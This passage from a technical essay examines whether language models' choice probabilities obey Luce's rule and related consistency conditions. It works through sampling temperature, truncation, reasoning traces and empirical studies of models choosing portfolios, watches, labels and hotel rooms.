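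A third version of their model drops an option when its weight falls below a fixed fraction of the best one's. Some inference software offers the same rule under the name min-p. This rule can also break regularity. Suppose A has a weight of 4, two other options have 3 each, and the fraction is two thirds. All three options are kept, and A is chosen 40% of the time. Adding an option with a weight of 5 causes both of the weaker ones to be dropped, and A's share rises to 44%.

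### Answers of several tokens

The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. X has three possible endings, and the complete answers X1, X2 and X3 have probabilities 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19. Y has only one ending. At $T = 1$, this is a softmax over the four complete answers, with the logarithms of their probabilities as scores. We learn very little from this, because any set of positive probabilities can be written that way.

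The description is uninformative because the software applies the temperature to each token separately, rather than using it to set the size of the noise in those scores.

| Answer | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ on each token | $T = 0.25$ on each token | $T = 0.5$ on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.210 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.157 |
| X2 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.276 | 0.143 |
| X3 | 0.190 | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.129 |
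| Y | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.571 |

Y is the most probable answer at $T = 1$. Reducing the noise on whole answers to $T = 0.5$ would raise its probability to 0.571. Reducing the token temperature to 0.5 instead lowers it to 0.308, and at 0.25 Y is less probable than each of the other three answers. Greedy decoding never produces Y because it chooses X as the first token.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature for each token is equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole answers. At $T = 0.5$, the token sampler adds up the probabilities of all answers that begin with X and squares the sum, giving X a weight of (0.21 + 0.20 + 0.19)² = 0.36. Sharpening whole answers squares each probability before adding, which gives 0.21² + 0.20² + 0.19² = 0.120. Only one answer begins with Y, with probability 0.40, so Y's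 weight is 0.16 under both methods. Y is therefore less likely than X with the token sampler but more likely when whole answers are sharpened.

The size of the discrepancy has a simple form. If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ at $T = 1$ and $q(y)$ its probability under token temperature $T$, then

$$\log q(y) = \frac{1}{T}\log p(y) - \sum_t \log Z_t, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}$$

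where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. Sharpening whole answers would subtract the same constant from every answer. The token sampler subtracts a sum that depends on the path. Where the model is certain of the next token, $Z_t$ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Where the model is uncertain and $T$ is below 1, $Z_t$ is small, and the answer gets a bonus. After X it is 0.334 at $T = 0.5$, so the three X answers gain a factor of about three over Y. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, express the same correction as a sum of entropies, one for each position in the answer. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the condition under which the two methods agree on the next token, which is that the corresponding factor for everything still to come is the same whichever token comes next. Single-token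 answers meet it, since nothing follows them. Longer answers generally don't.

An economist who treated token temperature as the noise scale on answers would infer utilities that change with temperature. In a single-utility softmax, $T$ times the log odds of Y against X1 equals the gap between their scores at every temperature. Here it is 0.64 at $T = 1$, 0.10 at $T = 0.5$ and −0.18 at $T = 0.25$. The economist would conclude that the chooser prefers Y at the two higher temperatures and X1 at the lowest, although the model's probabilities at $T = 1$ never changed.

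Sampling whole answers at a chosen temperature is possible in principle, and Karan and Du report large gains on reasoning tasks from an approximation to it. Their sampler repeatedly rewrites the end of a draft and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that this needs about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on one set of mathematics problems. An exact method would have to sum over every possible text, and Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the approximations fail to reproduce the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computation. The accuracy gains are therefore much stronger evidence that the approximations are useful than evidence about the distribution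 they draw from. A researcher with four permitted answers can avoid the approximations by computing the probability of each answer and applying the softmax to the logarithms.

Truncation also acts differently on longer answers. With top-p at 0.65, the sampler keeps both X and Y, but after X it cuts the third ending, X3. It then rescales within the X branch, which leaves X1 at 0.307, X2 at 0.293 and Y at 0.400. This raises the odds of X1 against Y from 0.53 to 0.77. Removing X3 and rescaling all the complete answers together would preserve the original odds and give 0.259, 0.247 and 0.494. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that for some language models the divergence between the distributions these two methods produce grows in proportion to the maximum length of the text.

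Some researchers score the text of each option instead of sampling an answer, and average the log-probability over the option's tokens so that long options aren't at a disadvantage. *From Retrieval to Weights* describes this as the standard method for models that do not follow instructions. Averaging can reverse the sampler's order. For example, an option of three tokens with probability 0.1 each has a total probability of 0.001. The sampler would produce a one-token option with probability 0.05 50 times as often, but the three-token option has the higher average log-probability. A softmax over these averages is a legitimate way to rank answers for accuracy, but it does not describe the sampler's choices.

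### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The sampler draws that text token by token, and the text then becomes part of what the model reads when it scores the options. If $r$ is a reasoning text and $u_a(r)$ is the logit of option $a$ after that text, the probability of answering $a$ with a single final token is

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\, \frac{\exp(u_a(r)/T)}{\sum_b \exp(u_b(r)/T)}$$

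This is a mixture of softmaxes, with one component for each text the model might write. Here the components are part of how the system works, as in the imaginary engineer's coin-tossing system, but a model that reasons first also leaves a written record of which component produced its answer.

Suppose a model writes one of two reasoning texts, each half the time, before choosing between A and B. After the first text it answers A with probability 0.9, and after the second with probability 0.1, so overall it answers A half the time. A model that wrote no reasoning and gave the two letters equal scores would also answer A half the time, and the two models could not be distinguished from their recorded letters alone, however many were collected.

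The texts can distinguish a mixture of two softmaxes from a single softmax. From the letters alone, the two models would tie, as they did earlier. In 1,000 runs we would expect about 500 of each text, with 450 As after the first and 50 after the second. Predicting A with probability 0.5 every time gives a log-likelihood of −693. Predicting it with probability 0.9 after the first text and 0.1 after the second gives −325, so the mixture fits better by 368.

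Real reasoning texts are harder to use because a text of several hundred tokens will almost never occur twice. If an analyst gives each text its own component, each component will have only one answer, and the perfect fit will be meaningless. With open weights, the analyst can compute each component exactly from the option logits at the end of the text. Otherwise, the analyst can rerun the model from a fixed text, or group texts by some feature, such as which consideration comes first, and check whether the groups predict answers in held-out runs. All of these methods have trouble with texts that end "so I choose A", because the final softmax then puts nearly all its probability on A, and conditioning on the text amounts to conditioning on the answer. It is more informative to condition on the text up to a point before it names an option.

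The mixture can also change the odds between two options when the menu changes, even if every score stays fixed. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 9, 1 and 1 after the first text, and 1, 9 and 9 after the second. If the menu is only A and B, the model picks each half the time. With C added, it picks A 43.5% of the time and B 28.2%, so the odds of A over B rise from 1 to about 1.5. Luce's rule holds within each component but not for the average, because C has a high weight after the same text as B and so takes more probability from B than from A. If the model writes the two texts equally often on both menus, a mixture over rankings still fits these choices. But the model writes its reasoning after reading the options, so adding C may change how often each text occurs, and then even regularity can fail.

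Whether these components exist and whether they should be called preferences are separate questions. There is some reason to call them preferences, because a text can state a priority that the answer depends on, and changing the text changes the answer. In Buchanan and Foster's choice between two portfolios, a text that emphasizes the second portfolio's higher return of 12% might lead to that portfolio, while a text that emphasizes possible losses might lead to the first. This resembles Loomes and Sugden's theory, in which a person draws one preference ordering from a set before each decision.

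A third text, however, might put returns first but wrongly give 12% as 2%, and so also lead to the first portfolio. Its component could have the same answer probabilities as the cautious text's. Components can differ because of a slip or a different reading of the facts as easily as because of a different priority, and the probabilities don't show which. Hydari and Iqbal note that a reasoning trace is another sampled sequence of tokens, and that variation between traces doesn't imply that the network contains a hidden mechanism for choosing paths.

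The number of components also has no natural limit, because a researcher can place a new text before the answer and obtain a new set of scores from the same weights. If each set counted as a preference the model holds, the model would hold as many preferences as there are texts, and calling them preferences would mean only that its answers depend on what it has just read. For the term to mean more than that, a few components would have to recur. Texts that dwell on losses would have to lead to the same trade-off between risk and return on portfolios the analyst had not yet tried, and the model would have to write such texts at a steady rate when nothing in the prompt called for them. Buchanan and Foster's estimates cannot show whether this happens, because they chose models that do not reason first and had them answer with a single token.

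## Do language models keep the same preferences across menus?

An experimenter can remove an option from a language model's menu by masking or relisting. In masking, the prompt lists A, B and C, the model scores all three letters, and the software excludes C before sampling an answer. In relisting, the experimenter writes a new prompt that lists only A and B, and the model computes new scores for them.

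Masking other options cannot change the odds of A against B, because both scores come from the same pass through the network. If an experimenter builds every menu this way, Luce's rule will hold exactly for any model, even one with untrained, random weights.

When the options are relisted, the model scores a new prompt, so a test is needed to show whether the odds between any two options stay constant. The studies below all use a new list for each menu, as a shopping assistant does when a product sells out.

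### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models available in June 2026 that answer without reasoning first. They read the logits directly for the seven models with public weights. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they sampled each menu repeatedly and counted the answers. They could read log-probabilities for the Google model in most tests. Each option was a portfolio with an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. The temperature was 1.

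To test constant odds, they offered a model two portfolios and then added a third, C, that was riskier than both and had a lower return. If $D$ is the change in the log-odds of A against B when C joins the menu, their index is

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(|D|)}$$

The odds change by a factor of $\exp(|D|)$. The index is 1 if the odds stay the same, 0.67 if they double or halve, and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third.

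They ran five other diagnostics. The transitivity score covers triples in which a model prefers the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third, and is the share in which it also prefers the first to the third. The test for position bias lists the same portfolio twice on a menu, and the score is 1 if the model splits evenly between the two labels and 0 if it always picks the same one. Another diagnostic measures how much probability the model puts on the permitted letters. The last two check that a model prefers a portfolio that is better on both return and risk, and that its preference switches somewhere along a path from a worse portfolio to a better one. All twelve models scored 1.000 on both.

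| Model | Constant odds | Transitivity | Probability off the menu | Identical options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.994 | 0.098 | 0.836 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.088 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.000 | 0.242 | 0.269 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.957 | 0.000 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
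| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 0.857 | 0.030 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.986 | 0.004 | 0.797 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

(The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its table has 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.)

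In a single comparison, Gemma 4's score of 0.122 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15, which is a change of 2.7 nats in log-odds. Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920 would mean a factor of about 1.2, or 0.16 nats. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and a change of one nat multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72). The scores in the table are averages over many comparisons, and because of the shape of the index, the average change in log-odds must be at least as large as these figures.

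The scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models also contain sampling error because they come from 50 answers per three-option menu. With an even split, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.28, so even a model with perfectly constant odds would score below 1. The open-weight scores have no sampling error, so a close comparison between GPT-4o and Gemma 4 would be unreliable.

### How the order can hold while the strength shifts

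Transitivity depends only on which option leads in each pair, while constant odds require the size of the lead to stay the same across menus. Suppose A leads B by 6 nats, about the average gap on menus where one portfolio is better on both counts. The model then chooses A over B 99.8% of the time. If adding C reduces the gap by 2.7 nats, A still gets 96% of the choices between the two, and an observer with a few dozen answers might not notice the change. If A led by only 1 nat, the same reduction would take its share from 73% to 15%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' order of preference is fairly stable but its intensity is not, and that the instability shows only when the models are nearly indifferent.

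High transitivity scores are also a weaker result than they may seem. Strong stochastic transitivity restricts both which option in a pair is chosen more often and by how much. The language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) violated it by more than sampling noise could explain.

The constant-odds index has its own problem, since it depends on the size of a model's logits. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra percentage point of expected return, with the risk term held fixed, adds 1.48 nats to a portfolio's score for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing the models' respective shifts of 2.7 and 0.16 nats by these figures gives roughly 1.8 and 4.2 percentage points of return. On this conversion, which treats each average score as if it came from a single comparison, Gemma 4 goes from the least stable of the seven open-weight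 models to the most stable.

The shift in nats determines how much a user's answers change, while the shift in percentage points is closer to what we ordinarily mean by a change in how much the model values a portfolio. Which measure to use therefore depends on the question.

A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper shows the effect of scale more directly. It used three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, trained towards the same nearly risk-neutral preference at target scales of 1, 2 and 4 nats per percentage point. Their constant-odds scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. If the shifts had grown only in proportion to the scale, the score at 4 nats would have been about 0.80, so part of the fall is due to scale and part to a real increase in sensitivity to the third option. Training can also reduce that sensitivity. The constant-odds score of a more risk-averse version rose from 0.587 to 0.800 when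 training included penalties for, among other things, letting a dominated third option change the odds.

The paper also has some evidence that a stable utility underlies choices between pairs. A formula with one coefficient for return and one for risk accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps on menus the authors selected to estimate those coefficients precisely. On pairs drawn at random from the same grid, it accounts for only 48% to 71%. One set of preferences is therefore a decent first approximation for these models, but the formula misses much of what determines their choices on ordinary pairs.

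The coefficients also depend on how the prompt presents the numbers. Replacing full sentences with a compact list reduced Llama 3.1 8B's estimated penalty for a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% from about 9 percentage points of return to about 0.15. For Gemma 4, the same penalty stayed between 4.4 and 5.0 points across all three wordings tried. At least for Llama, then, risk aversion has no single value across prompts.

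### Position bias

The order and labels of the options can each affect a language model's scores. To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster present each pair of portfolios twice, swapping their positions the second time. Suppose that the label A adds 1.4 nats and the first portfolio is worth 2 nats more than the second. A's score minus B's is then 3.4 nats when A labels the first portfolio and −0.6 when A labels the second. Half the difference between these gaps is 2, the effect of the portfolios, and half their sum is 1.4, the effect of the label or position. The constant-odds scores use gaps corrected in a similar way, so a simple preference for the first option does not explain them.

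Position bias is easy to miss when one option is clearly better. When a model chose the same position in both presentations of a pair, position decided the answer. Across the seven open-weight models, this happened in none of the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both counts, in 14% of pairs with a real trade-off, and in 42% of pairs designed to be equally good. The bias can be much stronger in other models. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which covered 17 models, product order affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano so strongly that higher ratings did little to change their choices.

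Reasoning before the answer does not reliably reduce the position effect either. Buchanan and Foster let four of the open-weight models explain themselves before answering. The effect in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63 nats, enough to turn an even choice into odds of about 14 to 1. It also rose in Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and in Qwen 3 8B it changed direction and became larger.

The authors suggest that position bias and the failure of constant odds have a common source, and write that the two scores "covary strongly", but the correlation across the twelve models in the table is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 splits its choices between identical portfolios fairly evenly but has one of the lowest constant-odds scores, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows the opposite pattern. Both scores also fall as logits grow, which could produce some correlation without any shared cause.

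### Can a mixture over rankings explain the portfolio results?

These results reject the first of the three outcomes set out earlier, that Luce's rule holds. Another step is needed to decide between the other two, because the odds can also change under a mixture over rankings.

If the chooser uses the same mixture over rankings on both menus, adding a rarely chosen option C can change the odds of A against B only slightly. By regularity, adding C cannot raise the probability of A or B. Their losses must add up to C's probability, so the odds stay the same if C is never chosen. If A and B start at 70% and 30% and C takes 1%, A keeps at least 69% and B at least 29%. The log-odds of A against B can then rise by at most $\log(0.30/0.29)$, or 0.034 nats, and fall by at most $\log(0.70/0.69)$, or 0.014 nats.

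In Buchanan and Foster's menus, C is worse than both other portfolios. On two-option menus of this kind, an average gap of 6.1 nats leaves the worse portfolio with about 0.2% of the probability. If C gets as small a share on a three-option menu, a shift of 1 or 2 nats between two closely matched portfolios would be far more than any mixture allows, which is the third outcome. But the limit is looser when one of the two portfolios already has very little probability. If B starts at 0.1% and loses half of that to C, the log-odds move by 0.69 nats. The published index averages over all the comparisons and ignores the direction of the shift, so it shows that Luce's rule fails but not whether a mixture could fit.

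*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study that puts World Values Survey questions to language models, gives an example of a clear failure in which a model is asked how important family is in its life. The model might give "very important" a probability of 84% when "not at all important" is on the list, but only 75% when that answer is removed, even though the removed answer had received very little probability. Adding the unpopular answer would therefore raise the probability of "very important" by 9 percentage points, which violates regularity. The figures are illustrative rather than measured from a named model, but the study found this pattern repeatedly.

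### Eighteen watches and every possible ranking

Chang and colleagues test regularity and the other Block-Marschak inequalities together by measuring how far a model's answers are from the nearest mixture over rankings. They used two recent low-cost models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The options were 18 Apple Watches, which can be ranked in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, and the test allows any mixture of those rankings.

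The prompt tells the model that it is buying a watch for itself, that it is "the one spending the money", and that it must reply with the number of one option. One sample menu has a 46 mm Series 11 watch in black at $329 and a 42 mm one in rose gold at $299. The experiment used every pair and triple of watches, plus 3% of the menus of each larger size, or 8,807 menus in all. Each model received each menu 2,000 times, for 17.6 million prompts per model, with the watches in a new random order each time.

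The distance is measured by putting the observed choice probabilities from every menu in one vector, then finding the mixture over rankings whose predicted probabilities have the smallest sum of squared differences from the observed ones. A distance of zero means that some mixture fits exactly.

| Model | Distance | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | 0.000 |
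| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | 0.000 |

The distances are hard to interpret because they add up differences over thousands of menus. We can treat them as Euclidean distances, as the paper does when constructing its intervals, and spread them evenly across the menus. GPT-6 Luna's distance is then equivalent to moving about 10 percentage points of probability from one watch to another on every menu, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's to moving about 5. With 2,000 answers per menu, sampling error alone would account for only 1 or 2 points. The difference between the two models is less certain, and the authors find it significant only at the 10% level.

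This is the third outcome, and no other study here establishes it with a formal test. These two models' answers about these watches do not come from any fixed collection of rankings, however large, drawn at fixed rates.

The prompt could still be the cause. Random ordering keeps position from favoring any particular watch, but it doesn't remove position's effect on the overall probabilities. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B and B to C, but always takes the third item in a list of three. It always takes A when offered only A and B, but takes each item a third of the time from randomly ordered lists of all three. Adding C raises B's probability from 0 to one third, so no mixture over rankings fits, even though the chooser's preferences never changed. Real position effects are milder, but they can also depend on the length of the list.

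The menu itself may also change how the model values a watch. For example, a price of $329 may look different beside $299 than beside $799. If the services drop unlikely tokens with top-p sampling, that alone can violate regularity, as the example with weights of 7, 3 and 1 showed. We can't identify the cause from a total distance alone, but comparing it with the distance for menus in a fixed order, or checking which menus contribute most to it, would help narrow down the possibilities.

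### A decision model and two baselines

A third study varies how the system reads its options, which makes the cause easier to see. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) of AltSlate Labs LLP tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before measuring anything, then made 299,463 calls to one version of the model.

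The task was limited to sorting customers' messages by what the customer wanted, or news stories by topic. Every question had a correct label, so the results concern judgement rather than preference. For each text, Jev chose between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then chose again with a third label added. The analysis of the resulting shifts covers the 647 texts for which both original labels had received at least 5% of the probability in a preliminary run.

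Identical calls to Jev can give different probabilities, so some of any measured shift is noise. To remove it, the authors ran every option set twice. If $D$ is the shift in log-odds, and $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the differences between repeats of the two-option and three-option sets, they computed

$$y = D^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}$$

On average, independent noise increases $D^2$ by the amount that the second term subtracts. The average of $y$ is therefore the average squared real shift, and the square root of that average is the shift's typical size.

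For comparison, they ran the same test on two small models. Kev-4B scores each option separately, without the others in its input, and then normalises the scores. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, they listed all the options in the prompt and read off the probability of each option's name.

| System | How it reads the options | Typical shift from one added option (nats) | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 255 options |
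|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | separately | 0.01–0.03 | 0.747 | 0.578 |
| Jev | as one list | 0.20–0.52 | 0.729 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | as a list in the prompt | 0.70–1.10 | 0.549 | 0.497 |

The accuracy figures cover only the contested texts, and most of the extra options in the last column come from unrelated subjects. The shifts for Jev and Qwen are for the two sets of customer messages.

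Kev-4B nearly satisfies constant odds, as expected of a system that scores options separately. Each option has one score whatever the menu, so this stability is almost as automatic as the stability that masking produces. Qwen's odds typically double or triple, or fall to a half or a third, when one option joins the list. On Buchanan and Foster's index, shifts of that size would score roughly 0.5 to 0.66, in the middle of their twelve models. But Qwen is barely more accurate than guessing on these two-option questions, so we may learn little from its shifts about a model that can do the task.

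Jev's results rule out Luce's rule and partly resemble the red and blue buses example. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the correct label's average probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas under Luce's rule, it would have fallen to about 49%. The original wrong label fell from about 34% to 24%, and the paraphrase got 12%. Neither original label's average probability rose, so a mixture over rankings can fit these averages, which is the second outcome.

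An unrelated news topic added as a label to a question about a bank customer's message received at most 0.1% of the probability on average, but the log-odds between the other two labels typically moved by 0.20 nats or more. Under any mixture over rankings, an added option that receives 0.1% can move the log-odds between two labels by at most about 0.01 if both start with at least 10%. This suggests the third outcome for at least some of the texts. It isn't proof, because the 0.1% is an average over texts and Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01. Rajput and colleagues leave a direct test of regularity to future work.

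The shift seems to come from the list of options within the question, not from the length of the call. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the correct label's average probability by less than 0.0006. Replacing the labels' names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moving the wording into a description didn't remove the shift. Padding the list with unrelated options increased the typical shift from 0.26 nats with four options to 1.02 with 255.

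Laya, a small open network that works in a similar way, behaves similarly. Its final layers let the options affect one another's scores. In *Rigel-Ladon*, an Intel study, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) found that each time the number of options doubled, the log-odds of the correct answer against a fixed rival rose by between 0.24 and 2.07 nats, depending on the version and the set of questions. The texts were synthetic, and another language model had labelled them. The released version also changed its answer on 31% of the questions over 24 random orderings of twelve options.

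Reading the options together can improve accuracy. Kev-4B's accuracy falls furthest as the list grows, because each wrong option takes a share of the probability regardless of the other options. Jev can also score options separately if it is asked a yes/no question about each one. When Rajput and colleagues did this, the typical shift fell below 0.02 nats, but Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. A developer could use the same method to keep a chat model's odds between portfolios or watches almost constant, but the model might then choose differently than it does when a user shows it the whole list.

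## Mixtures of a few orderings tested on held-out comparisons

An unrestricted mixture over rankings gives only a loose prediction for an unobserved pair of options. Suppose a language model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. By the triangle inequality, a mixture that fits those two figures can give A over C any probability from 30% to 100%. A single set of scores with Gumbel noise predicts one value, 78%, because the log-odds add along the chain (0.85 plus 0.41). If the model then picks A over C 45% of the time, that result contradicts the single set of scores but is still consistent with the unrestricted mixture.

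A mixture of a few components, each with its own scores, can also fail to match the data. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, and without a theory each pair has its own free probability. One set of scores has only 49 free values, because only differences between scores matter. A mixture of two softmaxes has 99 free values and a mixture of five has 249, still far fewer than 1,225. A researcher can hide a fifth of the pairs, fit the mixture to the rest, and check its predictions against the 245 hidden probabilities.

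The researcher has to hide whole pairs rather than single answers. If one answer in five were hidden from every pair, a plain table of 1,225 frequencies would predict the hidden answers well without any account of preference. When every answer about a pair is hidden, the table has no entry for that pair, so the prediction has to come from how each of its two options fared against the other 48.

### One utility per model

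Several recent studies start from a single utility, using a method from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The study presented each pair in both orders, usually with ten samples per prompt at a temperature of 1.

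They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has a normally distributed utility with its own mean $\mu$ and its own variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. The utility model's accuracy on test comparisons rose with the size of the language model. For the largest language models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the language model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large language models have coherent value systems.

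Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the fitted utilities correctly predict which option is chosen more often. It is a weak test of whether there is only one ordering, because a chooser with several orderings can score very well as long as its majority choices are consistent with a single ranking. In Si's snack data, one ranking predicts the favourite in all three pairs, an accuracy of 100%, even though the choice percentages violate strong stochastic transitivity and fit a mixture of four rankings.

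This affects how much we can conclude from a good score. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the method to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios and treats accuracy as a measure of coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses accuracy more modestly, as a sanity check before testing behaviour, and all 28 of its fits exceed 85% on held-out pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues also suggest an explanation for position effects, which is that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car. A fixed bonus for the label A, of the kind Buchanan and Foster measured, would produce the same pattern, because it decides the answer only when the two outcomes are nearly equal. Averaging over the two orders,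 which Mazeika and colleagues found improved accuracy on held-out pairs, is a sensible correction under either explanation.

A chooser with one mean utility per option and independent noise can badly violate strong stochastic transitivity if some options are noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.2 and 0.2. Then A beats B with probability 0.57, B beats C with probability 0.96, and A beats C with probability 0.63. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C with probability at least 0.96.

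### Whether one model can have varied tastes

Economists who study a population often fit a mixed logit, a softmax whose coefficients vary from person to person. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) chose not to. They had three language models make 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and other features, then used a single set of coefficients to work out what each feature was worth. For GPT-4o, access to the hotel club was worth an extra HK$1,349 a night.

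They argue that a mixed logit is "not conceptually warranted" for one language model. Because the architecture, parameters and prompt stay the same, each answer is an independent draw from one distribution, and they conclude that the variation is sampling noise rather than a difference in taste. The answers are indeed independent draws from one distribution, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because that distribution can itself be a mixture. The imaginary engineer's coin-tossing system also had fixed parameters and a fixed prompt, and its answers were independent draws from a mixture of two softmaxes.

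The hotel experiment ran at a temperature of zero, so it had almost no sampling noise. Reusens and colleagues explain that the random term in their model stands for unobserved variation between dilemmas, which would include trade-offs that shift from one dilemma to the next. The weakest fit, at least, leaves room for such shifts. McFadden's pseudo-R², the proportion by which a model shrinks the log-likelihood relative to an intercept-only model, was 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers fitted their model to all 240 dilemmas and held none out, so the study can't show whether a second set of coefficients would have predicted better.

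It does show how much the coefficients depend on the prompt. A shorter description of the hotel club cut its value to Llama from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Three examples of the user picking the more expensive room multiplied the club's value by 6 to 10, depending on the model. One set of coefficients per prompt is a sensible starting point, but whether one set is enough needs to be tested.

### Fifty options, seven models, four tasks

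Chawla, Thompson and Young test this question in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and four lists of 50 items. Two tasks call for a judgement about which of two jokes is funnier or which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The people come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars. The other two tasks have correct answers, and ask which of two US cities has more people or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

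Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four versions of the prompt and both orders of the items. The prompts differed in wording and in whether they assigned a role, such as professional comedian. Random letters stood for the two items. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the authors recorded only the final choice.

They first test whether any single utility could have produced the answers, then whether a mixture of several predicts held-out pairs better.

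The transitivity test orders the 50 items by their average win rate against the others and goes through all 19,600 triples. In each triple, it measures how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one falls short of the larger of the two neighbouring win rates. Strong stochastic transitivity requires no shortfall, but observed frequencies will show some anyway because they come from a limited number of answers.

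To find out how much to expect by chance, the authors fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. They generate 1,000 artificial data sets from it with the same number of answers per pair, and compare the average shortfall in these with the real one. (Using gaps in win rates in place of gaps in utility is an approximation, and their justification for it assumes that the utilities are fairly close together.)

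In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than chance would explain. The paper also reports the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, in case pooling them had created the effect. For the 27 of 28 model-task combinations listed, the excess was positive in all eight and significant at the 5% level.

### The mixture and its components

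The authors' alternative builds on the Bradley-Terry model, which is Luce's rule applied to pairs. Component $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$ and a score $\theta_{ik}$ for each item $i$. It also has a probability $\alpha_k$ of ignoring the scores and tossing a fair coin, since language models sometimes decline to choose or announce that they are picking at random. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

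$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}))}\right]$$

Including the coin-toss probabilities, a mixture of five components has 254 free values. The method's Bayesian prior favours putting most of the weight on a few components, so additional components get much weight only if the data support them.

The effective number of components is the exponential of the entropy of their weights. Two equal weights give 2, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. In the table, the number before the slash is this effective count. The number after it is the typical excess shortfall in the transitivity test, in percentage points, with prompt and order held fixed.

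| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 / 7.76 | 4.08 / 2.14 | 1.64† / 2.40 | 2.99 / 1.68 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 / 2.59 | 1.99 / 1.92 | 2.00 / 1.15 | 2.18 / 1.67 |
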